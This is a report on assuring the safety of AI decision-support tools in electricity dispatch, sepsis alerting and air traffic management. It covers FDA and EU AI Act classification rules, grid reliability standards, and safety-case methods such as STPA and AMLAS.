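# Safety assurance of AI decision support in energy dispatch, clinical care and traffic management

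## Three kinds of advisory system and what assuring them means

Decision support is software that gives a person a forecast, an alert, an option or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Electricity control rooms, hospitals and traffic control centres have long used alarms and simulators to detect problems. Newer tools, many built with artificial intelligence, predict problems hours ahead or propose how to respond. Assurance means producing evidence, and an argument from that evidence, that such a system is safe enough for a stated use.

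Electricity grids are behind hospitals in adopting AI decision support. Models that predict sepsis already run inside ordinary hospital record systems. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes the Dutch tool GridOptions as the first AI-based decision support to reach a transmission operator's control room. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found that tools of this type remained in test environments or gave control rooms only limited support.

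### An overloaded line

Power lines heat up and sag as they carry more current, so grid operators keep every line below a thermal limit. They also plan for a stricter condition called N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single component. When the next day's forecast shows that the grid would not meet this condition, operators can change the dispatch (how much power each source produces from minute to minute), but this is expensive. They can instead open and close switches inside substations to send the current along a different path, which costs little beyond wear on the switches.

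GridOptions helps operators at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, choose switch settings (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, *GridOptions Tool*). It uses TenneT's own grid model and next-day forecasts of generation and demand to calculate the flows for every permitted switch setting in a part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. It discards the settings that overload a line and combines the rest into some 20 to 30 day-long schedules. TenneT's ordinary operational simulator recalculates each schedule, and a dashboard shows how heavily each would load the grid and how much switching it would take. The operator chooses a schedule the evening before and can wait about an hour for the results. Simple schedules often lower the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%. In the first deployment, TenneT replaced the daily search with a fixed shortlist, revised perhaps once a month,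 partly because the computation took too long and partly because a new set of unfamiliar schedules every day would have been too much for operators to take in.

Operators may have only minutes to make the same decision. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), from UCTE, then the association of continental Europe's grid operators, describes one such case. At 03:01 a Swiss line disconnected after a flashover to a tree. Its load shifted to a neighbouring line, which could bear the overload for about 15 minutes, a limit the operators did not know. At 03:11 the Swiss coordination centre telephoned Rome and asked for a 300-megawatt cut in imports; the cut took ten minutes and was too small. The right remedy was to shut down the pumps at Italy's pumped-storage plants, which were drawing about 3,500 megawatts. At 03:25 the second line failed. Italy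 lost its remaining links to the rest of Europe about 12 seconds later, the national system collapsed two and a half minutes after that, and Sicily did not have full power again until 21:40.

No AI was involved, but this shows what can happen when a recommendation is late and inadequate. In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues use the term Last Time To Decide for the latest moment at which an action can start and still work, which is the deadline minus the time the action takes. An import cut that took ten minutes to carry out therefore had to start by about 03:06, five minutes before anyone made the phone call. Software can produce recommendations much faster. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) presents an experimental assistant that suggests switching actions in less than a second,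 leaving the operator most of the available time to evaluate them.

### A sepsis alert

In sepsis, the body's runaway response to an infection damages its organs, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model named COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, the software pulls laboratory results, vital signs, age, sex, existing illnesses and current medication from each patient's electronic record and computes a risk score for the onset of sepsis within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears when a nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the main factors behind the score. The nurse can dismiss the suspicion of infection, record that treatment or tests are already under way, or commit to notifying a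 doctor immediately. Nurses chose the last option in over half of their responses. The doctor then decides on treatment.

Clinicians have little time to do this. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) call for antibiotics ideally within one hour of recognition when the patient is in septic shock or probably has sepsis. When sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they suggest a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence behind these limits as very low.

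A missed case can use up those hours, and a false alarm can lead to unnecessary antibiotics. The San Diego team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and earlier work at that setting had found that only 20.1% of alerts were right. Even so, each nurse received just 1.65 alerts a month. The load may be heavier elsewhere. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* reports that clinicians gave frequent false alerts, and the fatigue that follows, among their reasons for distrusting such systems. The alert's settings create a less obvious risk, because once a nurse dismisses the suspicion of infection, the alert stays silent for that patient for eight hours. A hasty dismissal can therefore silence it for longer than the whole treatment window.

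### Flights around a storm

Traffic flow management means planning routes and departure times so that demand fits capacity. Air traffic controllers have the separate job of keeping aircraft apart. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs flow management from a national Command Center, together with regional centres and the airlines. The FAA's *Traffic Management Overview* distinguishes strategic planning, which is regional or national and looks two to eight hours ahead, from tactical work, which is local and takes less than two hours. When thunderstorms block the usual routes, the FAA's *Section 16. Severe Weather Avoidance Plan (SWAP)* gives the Command Center the final say over reroutes. Regional centres should, where possible, coordinate at least two hours ahead on any plans that affect their neighbours. The FAA's *Section 22. National Playbook* describes a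 set of storm routes that the agency has already validated and agreed with the centres concerned.

An advisory system for this job would take in weather forecasts, flight plans, airspace closures and the capacity and staffing of each sector (a block of airspace under one control position). It would then predict overloads or propose reroutes. The FAA's SMART programme is one attempt at such a system. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar system for European supervisors, who decide when to split or merge sectors and currently have to combine information from several platforms. The proposed system predicts when the current sector division will no longer suit the traffic and shows alternatives on a map.

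A poor reroute mostly causes delays, but they can be extensive. The FAA warns that small local disruptions can lead to delays and cancellations across the whole country. A poor reroute can also affect safety, because sending too many aircraft into one sector strains the controller there and raises the chance of a serious incident. Train dispatchers face a similar problem, often with less time to decide. After an accident or a technical failure, they may have minutes to change a train's speed, path or platform, and each local change affects other trains in a dense timetable.

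### What the software hands over

COMPOSER's risk score is a forecast that can later be checked against what happened. The threshold turns the forecast into an alert, and whoever sets it decides how many false alarms to accept for each case caught. The review *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* lists where to set the threshold and who should receive the alert among the central questions in using such a model, and finds that the literature treats them inconsistently.

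GridOptions returns a set of options, each with its advantages and drawbacks. Software can also rank the options, which saves time but replaces the operator's weighing of cost against risk with its own. If the software gives a single recommendation, the operator can only accept or reject it. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that presenting evidence for and against several options makes better use of an operator's expertise and reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. That seems plausible as a design principle, but whether operators behave that way needs to be tested in experiments.

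A system that offers a set of options can fail by omitting good ones. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) score day-ahead switching schedules on four measures: the worst line loading, the complexity of the switch settings, the number of changes, and the hours spent away from the standard configuration. They keep a schedule unless another is at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. On data from the Dutch grid, an evolutionary search, a common shortcut for problems of this size, missed schedules with few changes and no predicted overload that their exact method found. An operator who saw only the evolutionary search's results would have been unlikely to notice that these schedules were missing.

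Advisory systems also differ in how they produce advice. A predictive model takes a fixed set of inputs and returns a number or a category. A large language model takes text and generates text, so nobody can list its possible inputs or outputs in advance. GridOptions has no learned model at its core, although its makers describe it as AI. It computes power flows from physics and searches for the cheapest path through the day. One product can combine several of these methods. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes an extension of COMPOSER that adds a language model. When the risk score is close to the threshold, and only then, the language model reads the clinical notes and weighs sepsis against conditions that resemble it. *Digital Twin + AI* (Choi, Jain and Zhang, 2024) outlines an assistant for grid operators that would generate recommendations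 from their notes, reliability standards and simulations.

### Advising and acting

Choi and colleagues are blunt about who decides: the operator, and not the AI. Leyli-abadi and colleagues set out the alternatives. In the most conservative arrangement the software gathers information and may suggest a course, and a human carries out every action. In a joint arrangement human and AI both decide and act, each watching the other. Under full AI control the software executes whole tasks and the human only orchestrates them. GridOptions stays within the first arrangement, and its developers want it to prove reliable there before anyone tries another. (The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, has a comparable scale that runs from level 0 to level 3.)

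The distinction matters for assurance because a wrong recommendation has to get past a person before it does harm. The amount of protection depends on whether that person has time to check the recommendation and independent grounds for disagreeing with it. People also tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The protection is weaker still when the system misses a recommendation it should have made, because the person has no alert to review.

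### What assurance has to show

EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. The intended use is the stated task, users and conditions for which a developer offers a system and an assessor judges it. The operating domain is the range of conditions in which evidence shows that the system works. COMPOSER's intended use is to alert emergency nurses to adults at risk of sepsis. The evidence on its bedside use comes from two departments of one academic health system, and Boussina and colleagues themselves call for tests in community hospitals and in places with weaker computing infrastructure.

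Verification shows that a system meets its written specification, and validation shows that it does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Groeneveld and colleagues use a simplified power-flow calculation, and a schedule passes if that calculation shows no thermal overload after any single loss on their list. They point out that a pass does not certify voltage, dynamic stability, protection settings or even feasibility under the full alternating-current equations. The program could therefore meet its specification and still produce an unsafe plan. GridOptions runs the full equations on its selected schedules, which addresses part of this problem.

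Engineers normally verify conventional software by breaking each requirement into smaller ones until every piece corresponds to code that they can inspect and test. EASA notes that this breakdown may not fully describe a system that learns from data, because nobody can separate the model's behaviour from the data and training that produced it.

Sepsis alerts show the difference. Older ones followed written clinical criteria, such as low blood pressure or a checklist of inflammatory signs. An engineer could trace every line of such an alert to a requirement, but Boussina and colleagues report that the alerts were often wrong and did not improve patients' outcomes. COMPOSER replaces the written criteria with a neural network fitted to past patients' records. No requirement specifies what the network should return for a 70-year-old with a particular pulse and blood lactate, and the network is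 needed largely because nobody can write one. An assessor can examine how the model performs on records it was not trained on, how closely those records resemble future patients, and what happens when an input is missing or wrong. As a partial safeguard, COMPOSER compares each case with its training data and marks unfamiliar ones "indeterminate" instead of scoring them.

This sort of evidence can also become outdated. EASA says learned systems may be sensitive to changes in operating context, data quality and model updates, among other things.

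### The three settings compared

How much of this evidence anyone can obtain depends on the setting.

| Decision | Time to decide | Can people undo an error? | Does an independent check exist? | When is the true outcome known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving an overloaded line | An evening when planning ahead; about 15 minutes or less in an emergency | Yes, by switching back, until lines start to disconnect | Largely: a physical simulator can recalculate the flows | Within minutes to a day |
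| Acting on a sepsis alert | One to three hours | Doctors can stop needless antibiotics; nobody can recover lost hours | No single test; only clinical judgement | After several days |
| Rerouting flights around a storm | Two to eight hours; under two for local changes | Partly: planners can revise the plan, but delays remain | Partly: pre-validated routes and review by other centres | Within hours, once the storm has passed |

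The column on independent checks probably matters most. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but that a tool people rely on without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Grid tools come closest to the first case, while sepsis tools are firmly in the second because SCCM's guidelines advise against ruling sepsis in or out on any single test.

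Outcome measures also need careful interpretation. Boussina and colleagues counted a patient as septic if they had a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics and a worsening organ-failure score. An alert can prompt clinicians to order cultures and give antibiotics, so the system under test may influence the measure used to judge it. In energy dispatch and traffic management, the outcome is known sooner, but only for the plan the operator chose. Evaluators can only estimate how a rejected reroute would have affected that day's traffic.

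### The chain of assurance

Assurance continues throughout a system's working life. It starts with the rules that determine which systems must be checked. A safety case then links each hazard to the relevant tests. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The tests differ for clinical, grid and traffic advice. Once the system is running, a runtime guard may sit between the software and the user. This is an independent check that can block or correct an unsafe output before it takes effect. The user's own review is a further barrier. Organisations can introduce a system in stages, starting with shadow mode, in which it runs on live data without affecting any decision. After that, they have to watch for drift, a change in data or conditions that alters the model's performance, and keep the logs and incident reports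 that outside inspectors need to work out what happened.

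## How the rules decide which systems are checked

A decision support tool has to be tested only if the law covers it. In both the United States and the European Union, that depends largely on the intended use its maker describes. One product may therefore need an outside assessment before sale while another, built on nearly the same software, needs none.

### Four criteria for clinical software

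The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to help diagnose, treat or prevent disease. A device may need the agency's clearance or approval before it goes on sale. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from this regime through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency reads that exclusion. Software falls outside device regulation only if it meets all four of these criteria:

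1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
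4. It allows that professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the maker does not intend anyone to rely primarily on the software.

The first two criteria concern what goes into the software. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor counts as a pattern, so software that analyses it remains a device. The FDA accepts that the two categories lie on a continuum. The third criterion limits the exclusion to tools for licensed professionals, so a tool that advises patients or their carers is still a device.

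The fourth criterion requires the most of the maker. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling name the intended users and patients, explain in plain language how the algorithm works, describe the data behind it and report the results of validation studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected inputs. A doctor could use this information to judge whether the tool suits their own patients. But if the tool falls outside device regulation, the FDA does not review this material before sale, and the doctor may have only the maker's account of its own validation.

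Congress still allowed the health secretary to return a type of software to regulation, after notice and public comment, if the secretary finds that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January. The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the 2022 guidance classed software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, or if it calculated a risk score for a particular disease. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), developers could not easily both follow good practice and satisfy the FDA where good practice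 allowed only one option.

The FDA still holds that software giving a specific diagnostic or treatment output fails the third criterion. But it now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software otherwise meets all the criteria. For a developer, this policy, known as enforcement discretion, has the same immediate result as an exclusion, but Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA can withdraw it if it sees a need.

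The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", as Arnold & Porter's *FDA “Cuts Red Tape” on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes, so the developer makes the first judgement about what qualifies. In the guidance, the agency also takes a broader view of what counts as medical information and asks for less detail about the algorithm. Arnold & Porter reports that the FDA removed the 2022 passage on automation bias, whereas Gonzalez and Newberger find that the agency moved the discussion to the fourth criterion, where it considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is.

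### One tool, two answers

One of the FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events. It uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

The software meets the first criterion because it takes in finished test results and does not analyse an image or a heart trace. It meets the second because doctors routinely use this sort of information when caring for a patient. For the third, the score goes to a health professional to consider, but because it is a single specific output, the software is covered by the FDA's leniency and not by the statutory exclusion. To meet the fourth, the maker has to explain the score well enough for a doctor to review its basis, and the doctor has to have time to do so. If the software meets these conditions, the maker can sell it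 without FDA review.

If the same software used the same inputs to predict the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. Under the fourth criterion, the FDA reasons that a professional facing a time-critical decision is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The guidance contains several more such pairs.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | A change that brings the software under device rules |
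|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings | Also analyses the image to produce the findings |
| Suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Suggests one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation of care |

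By the same reasoning, COMPOSER, the sepsis alert used in San Diego, would probably count as a device because it forecasts sepsis over the next four hours and its value depends on a quick response. It may also fail the first criterion because it uses vital signs every hour. The FDA generally accepts routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters but treats repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern.

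Using urgency to decide which systems are checked makes sense, but the exact cutoff is unclear. Gonzalez and Newberger note that 24 hours is evidently too short for the cardiovascular score, but that the FDA does not say how long would be enough.

### Europe's separate routes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, control the quality of training and test data, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight, among other things. A system can be classed as high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, or because it is part of a product that existing EU safety laws cover.

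Annex III covers safety components used in the management and operation of electricity supply and road traffic. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines add the condition that the organisation using the system must be a "critical entity", a status that national governments assign under a separate EU directive. The same software used by an operator without that status would not be high-risk under this heading. Even if an infrastructure system meets every condition, Article 43 of the Act lets its maker assess its compliance without an outside body.

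Clinical tools usually come under the AI Act through medical device law. The Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas explains that this product route applies only where the sector's law already requires an independent assessor, known as a notified body. That assessor then checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same procedure. A sepsis alert sold in Europe could therefore face an outside assessment that a grid tool would not.

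During the 2026 negotiations over amendments to the Act, the European Parliament proposed moving all these product laws, including the one on medical devices, to a part of the Act with far fewer direct duties. According to a Council of the EU paper (2026), member states did not support this because it would largely exempt those sectors from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the final compromise moved the machinery law. The compromise also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where makers can skip AI Act duties that sector law already covers to an equal or higher standard.

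Civil aviation and rail were already in Section B of Annex I, the part with fewer direct duties. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in these sectors, chiefly the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the articles that amend the sector's own laws. Under the amendments in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026), the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in aviation. The Act amends rail law in a similar way. The maker of a flight rerouting adviser will therefore have to follow whatever aviation rules result, and EASA has proposed specifications for that purpose.

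### Whether advice counts as a safety component

For grid and road tools, classification depends on the term "safety component", which the EU redefined in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text. A component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. A new exclusion covers systems used solely for non-safety aspects of, for example, user assistance, performance optimisation or service efficiency, but it does not apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

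In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers explain that they changed the definition because they considered the old one unclear and likely to class too many systems as high-risk. They also specify that the provider, usually the company that makes the system, determines its intended purpose. This gives providers considerable influence over how their systems are classified, although the test about dangerous failures should limit it.

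The definition makes no exception for tools that only advise. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), according to Cuatrecasas, human involvement does not prevent a system from being high-risk. Even so, most of the Commission's examples of advisory tools for the grid are outside the high-risk class. The draft guidelines are not binding, and they date from May, two months before the definition changed.

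One of the European Commission's examples is software that predicts an outage and warns a grid control centre, where an operator can switch loads to prevent it. The Commission does not consider this software high-risk. It argues that the warning is one precaution among several, that the grid can run safely without it, and that a false prediction does not cause an outage. This argument covers false alarms but barely addresses missed warnings. If operators come to depend on the software, a missed warning could leave them less prepared than if they had never had it. The argument therefore holds only while the other precautions work and operators keep using them.

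The Commission's conclusion is harder to accept in another example, software that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for instance at 15-minute intervals, under human supervision. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could mislead grid staff and market traders, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but it finds no direct link between the system and potential harm. Under the new definition, the test is whether a failure endangers people or property, and the word "direct" does not appear. A court might well read the definition more broadly than the Commission does, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

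The draft also treats two very similar tools differently. McCann FitzGerald lists software that detects anomalies in grid data as a high-risk example when it monitors critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. The European Commission describes that tool as supporting decision-making. Yet the Commission places another anomaly detector outside the high-risk class because a human operator checks its findings and it merely "enriches" the decision. A developer could reasonably struggle to tell which example applies.

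The rules are clearer for road traffic. A system that adjusts traffic lights in response to traffic is high-risk, while a platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change is not.

GridOptions would probably fall outside the class on the Commission's reasoning, because operators have an evening to choose a schedule and a separate simulator has already recalculated each one. An assistant that recommended emergency action during the 15 minutes before a line fails would be much more likely to fall within it, because its whole purpose would be to prevent a blackout and operators would have little chance to catch an error.

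### When the European duties apply

As of December 2026, none of the high-risk duties apply yet to tools in these settings. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which began as the Commission's "digital omnibus" proposal, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including grid and road traffic tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

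The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. Companies that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching legal requirement, but most requirements have no such standard yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the EU's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. The new dates are fixed regardless of when the remaining standards appear, so Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

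Many existing tools may never come under the rules. A system already on the market or in service before the relevant date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Legal 500, lawmakers intend this test to apply to each type and model, which suggests that later copies of an unchanged product would also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. GridOptions is already in a control room, so even if a court classed it as high-risk, TenneT could keep using the present design indefinitely, unless TenneT counted as a public authority.

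### American grid control rooms

The binding rules for the US power grid are reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes and can enforce them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They apply to an AI adviser indirectly, by covering the people who use it and the computers it runs on.

NERC's standard PER-003 requires the organisations that run the transmission grid to staff their real-time control positions with certified operators. The certificate is evidence that an operator knows how to run a grid, but it provides no evidence about the software the operator uses.

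In Order No. 919, published in the Federal Register (2026), FERC approved 11 revised cybersecurity standards, known as the CIP standards, which cover areas including staff training, system access, configuration changes, suppliers, incident reporting and recovery. A utility that added an AI tool to a protected control system would have to control access to the tool and manage changes to it. Whether a tool counts as part of such a system depends partly on timing, because NERC's long-standing definition covers equipment whose failure or misuse would affect the grid within 15 minutes. A real-time assistant could meet that test, while a tool that planned the next day's switching might not.

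The revised standards also include an exception that could matter for closed commercial products. If a system is technically unable to perform a required security action, the utility can choose an equally effective alternative. NERC gave the example of a "black box" device with few configuration options. FERC worried that utilities would grant themselves this exception without oversight. It ordered NERC to set criteria for its use, require utilities to report when they invoke it, and send FERC an annual summary. Utilities can adopt the new standards early, but under NERC's timetable they do not become mandatory until about July 2028.

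All 11 standards are about security. They make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a tool's advice, but a tool could satisfy every one of them and still recommend a switching plan that overloads a line. Under these standards, the utility decides how thoroughly to test the advice.

### The argument over exempting advice

One argument for light rules is that strict ones can keep useful tools from the people who need them. FDA Commissioner Makary presented the January guidance as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation, and Arnold & Porter expects it to let developers introduce new products with fewer resources. Gonzalez and Newberger have doubts about the changes but agree that the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software. The old rule on single recommendations, for example, gave developers a reason to add options that no competent doctor would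 choose.

A licensed doctor is responsible for the treatment decision and already draws on textbooks, guidelines and colleagues, none of which the FDA approves. One could also argue that software belongs in the same category if it shows the reasons for its recommendations and the doctor has time to consider them.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only bought time. In the recitals to the amending regulation, EU lawmakers concede that compliance has been more burdensome than expected, but they attribute this to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities, not to the requirements themselves.

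Critics of the exemptions worry about tools that shape decisions without any outside assessment. Gonzalez and Newberger ask whether the FDA has put innovation ahead of patient safety, and warn that risk scores and suggested diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them. The comparison with a textbook is weak on this point. If a model gives a patient a 10% risk when the true figure is 30%, the doctor can see the inputs and read about the method, but cannot detect the error from that one patient, even after the outcome is known. Finding it requires comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients, which a manufacturer, hospital or regulator can do.

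*EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the AI Act's exemption for existing systems a loophole. He warns that it encourages companies to sell risky products before the delayed deadline. The incentive is real, but it should be weaker for products that need frequent redesign, because a significant change brings them under the Act.

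The argument from professional responsibility works best for tools like GridOptions, whose users have both time and an independent way to check the advice. The FDA's criteria cover time and explanation, but not whether the doctor can independently test the answer. A one-year risk score can therefore go unreviewed because the decision is not urgent, even though the doctor has no practical way to tell whether the score is accurate.

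## How a safety case links hazards to evidence

A hospital or grid operator needs good reasons to believe that a new advisory tool is safe enough to use, even if the law does not require an outside assessment. The argument in a safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this alert is acceptably safe in this emergency department". That claim rests on narrower ones, which rest on evidence such as test results.

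*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes how engineers of aircraft controls and similar systems build up to this argument. The engineers describe the environment and what the system has to do in it, look for hazards (circumstances that could lead to harm), write safety requirements to prevent or limit each one, and check that the requirements would do so. They then design, build and verify the system. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from faulty software that slipped through verification, and that the failures were in the requirements. Before the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could cause a control system to push the aircraft's nose down.

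### Finding what could go wrong

In HAZOP, a long-established method, a team asks what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest that for AI the team may need to consider other faults, such as an output that "is a lie" or "is biased".

HAZOP is good at finding faulty outputs. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) also covers accidents in which, as *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) puts it, no component may have failed. It has four steps, which a hospital could apply to COMPOSER, the San Diego sepsis alert, as follows:

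1. List the losses to prevent. Here they are death or injury from late treatment, and harm from needless antibiotics.
2. Draw who controls what, and what information comes back. The software alerts the nurse, the nurse notifies the doctor, the doctor treats the patient, and new test results enter the record. Above them are the committee that sets the alert threshold and the managers who decide staffing.
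3. Find the unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone fails to take it, takes it when they should not, takes it at the wrong time, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about.

One such action is the nurse's dismissal of a suspected infection alert, because it silences the alert for eight hours. Dismissal is reasonable if the early results look harmless, but if the patient then deteriorates, the silence lasts too long, even though the software, the laboratory and the nurse have all done what the hospital expected. The hospital could have the silence end early if the risk score rises sharply. It could also look at staffing, because a nurse with too many patients is more likely to dismiss an alert in haste.

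Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to doctors who use AI diagnoses. Their hazards include automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which doctors reject good advice. They turn each hazard into a constraint, then derive guidelines for the user interface. Some constraints mostly restate the hazard as a prohibition, such as that the clinician must not rely too heavily on the system. Nobody can test that constraint until someone decides how many of the system's wrong diagnoses doctors may accept.

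### Setting a tolerable risk

The next step is to decide how often each hazard may occur. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists three sources for this limit: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the judgement of experts and users. The limit for a sepsis alert can come from the performance of current care, and the limit for a grid tool can come from the N-1 rule. The choice is partly political, because people seem to tolerate deaths in cars more readily than deaths in aircraft or trains, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out.

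How accurate an advisory tool must be depends on how far its safety case relies on the user to catch errors. If doctors catch half of an alert's errors, the alert can make twice as many for the same risk to patients. Hawkins and colleagues let developers take such scrutiny into account, provided they also consider automation bias. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that medical AI often relies on the practitioner it advises for safety, whereas safety-critical systems are generally expected to meet their requirements without human intervention. An advisory tool can act only through its user, so it makes little sense for the safety case to leave the user out. But a safety case that assumes doctors catch half the errors needs evidence for that figure, just as it needs evidence for the software's accuracy.

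### From a risk limit to a requirement for the model

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) describes a neural network that detects No Entry signs in camera images from a taxiing aircraft, so that the system can alert the pilots when they approach one. Because the pilots are already watching for signs, a faulty alert counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance allows once in 1,000 flight hours. Engineers divide this allowance among all the parts that could fail, and the sign detector's share is two missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

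The detector examines 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network fails on each image with probability p, and the failures are independent, then:

P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

The result stays below two in 10,000 as long as p is below about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1. At that limit, a network that overlooks the sign in one image out of ten would miss it altogether about five times in 100,000.

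This depends heavily on the images being independent. Successive images show almost the same scene, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, where the network detects the sign in all 12 images or in none, it would miss one sign in ten, or 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent. The assumption is used only to set the requirements, and engineers must verify the finished detector on realistic sequences. An hourly sepsis score has the same problem, because a patient's readings at three o'clock closely resemble those at two.

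### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learning component. It has six stages, and each ends with a piece of argument in a standard pattern. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence.

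In the first stage, scoping, the team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the component must meet. For a sepsis alert, one requirement might be to warn staff early enough for treatment to start on time. The team also describes the setting, including how closely a clinician will check the output.

The second stage turns this into measurable requirements for performance and robustness. For example, the model might have to flag 80% of cases, even when a laboratory value is missing. Clinical experts then review whether a model that met these requirements would be safe. Average accuracy is not enough, because some errors do more harm than others. Labelling an urgent eye patient as suitable for observation is worse than labelling a semi-urgent one that way.

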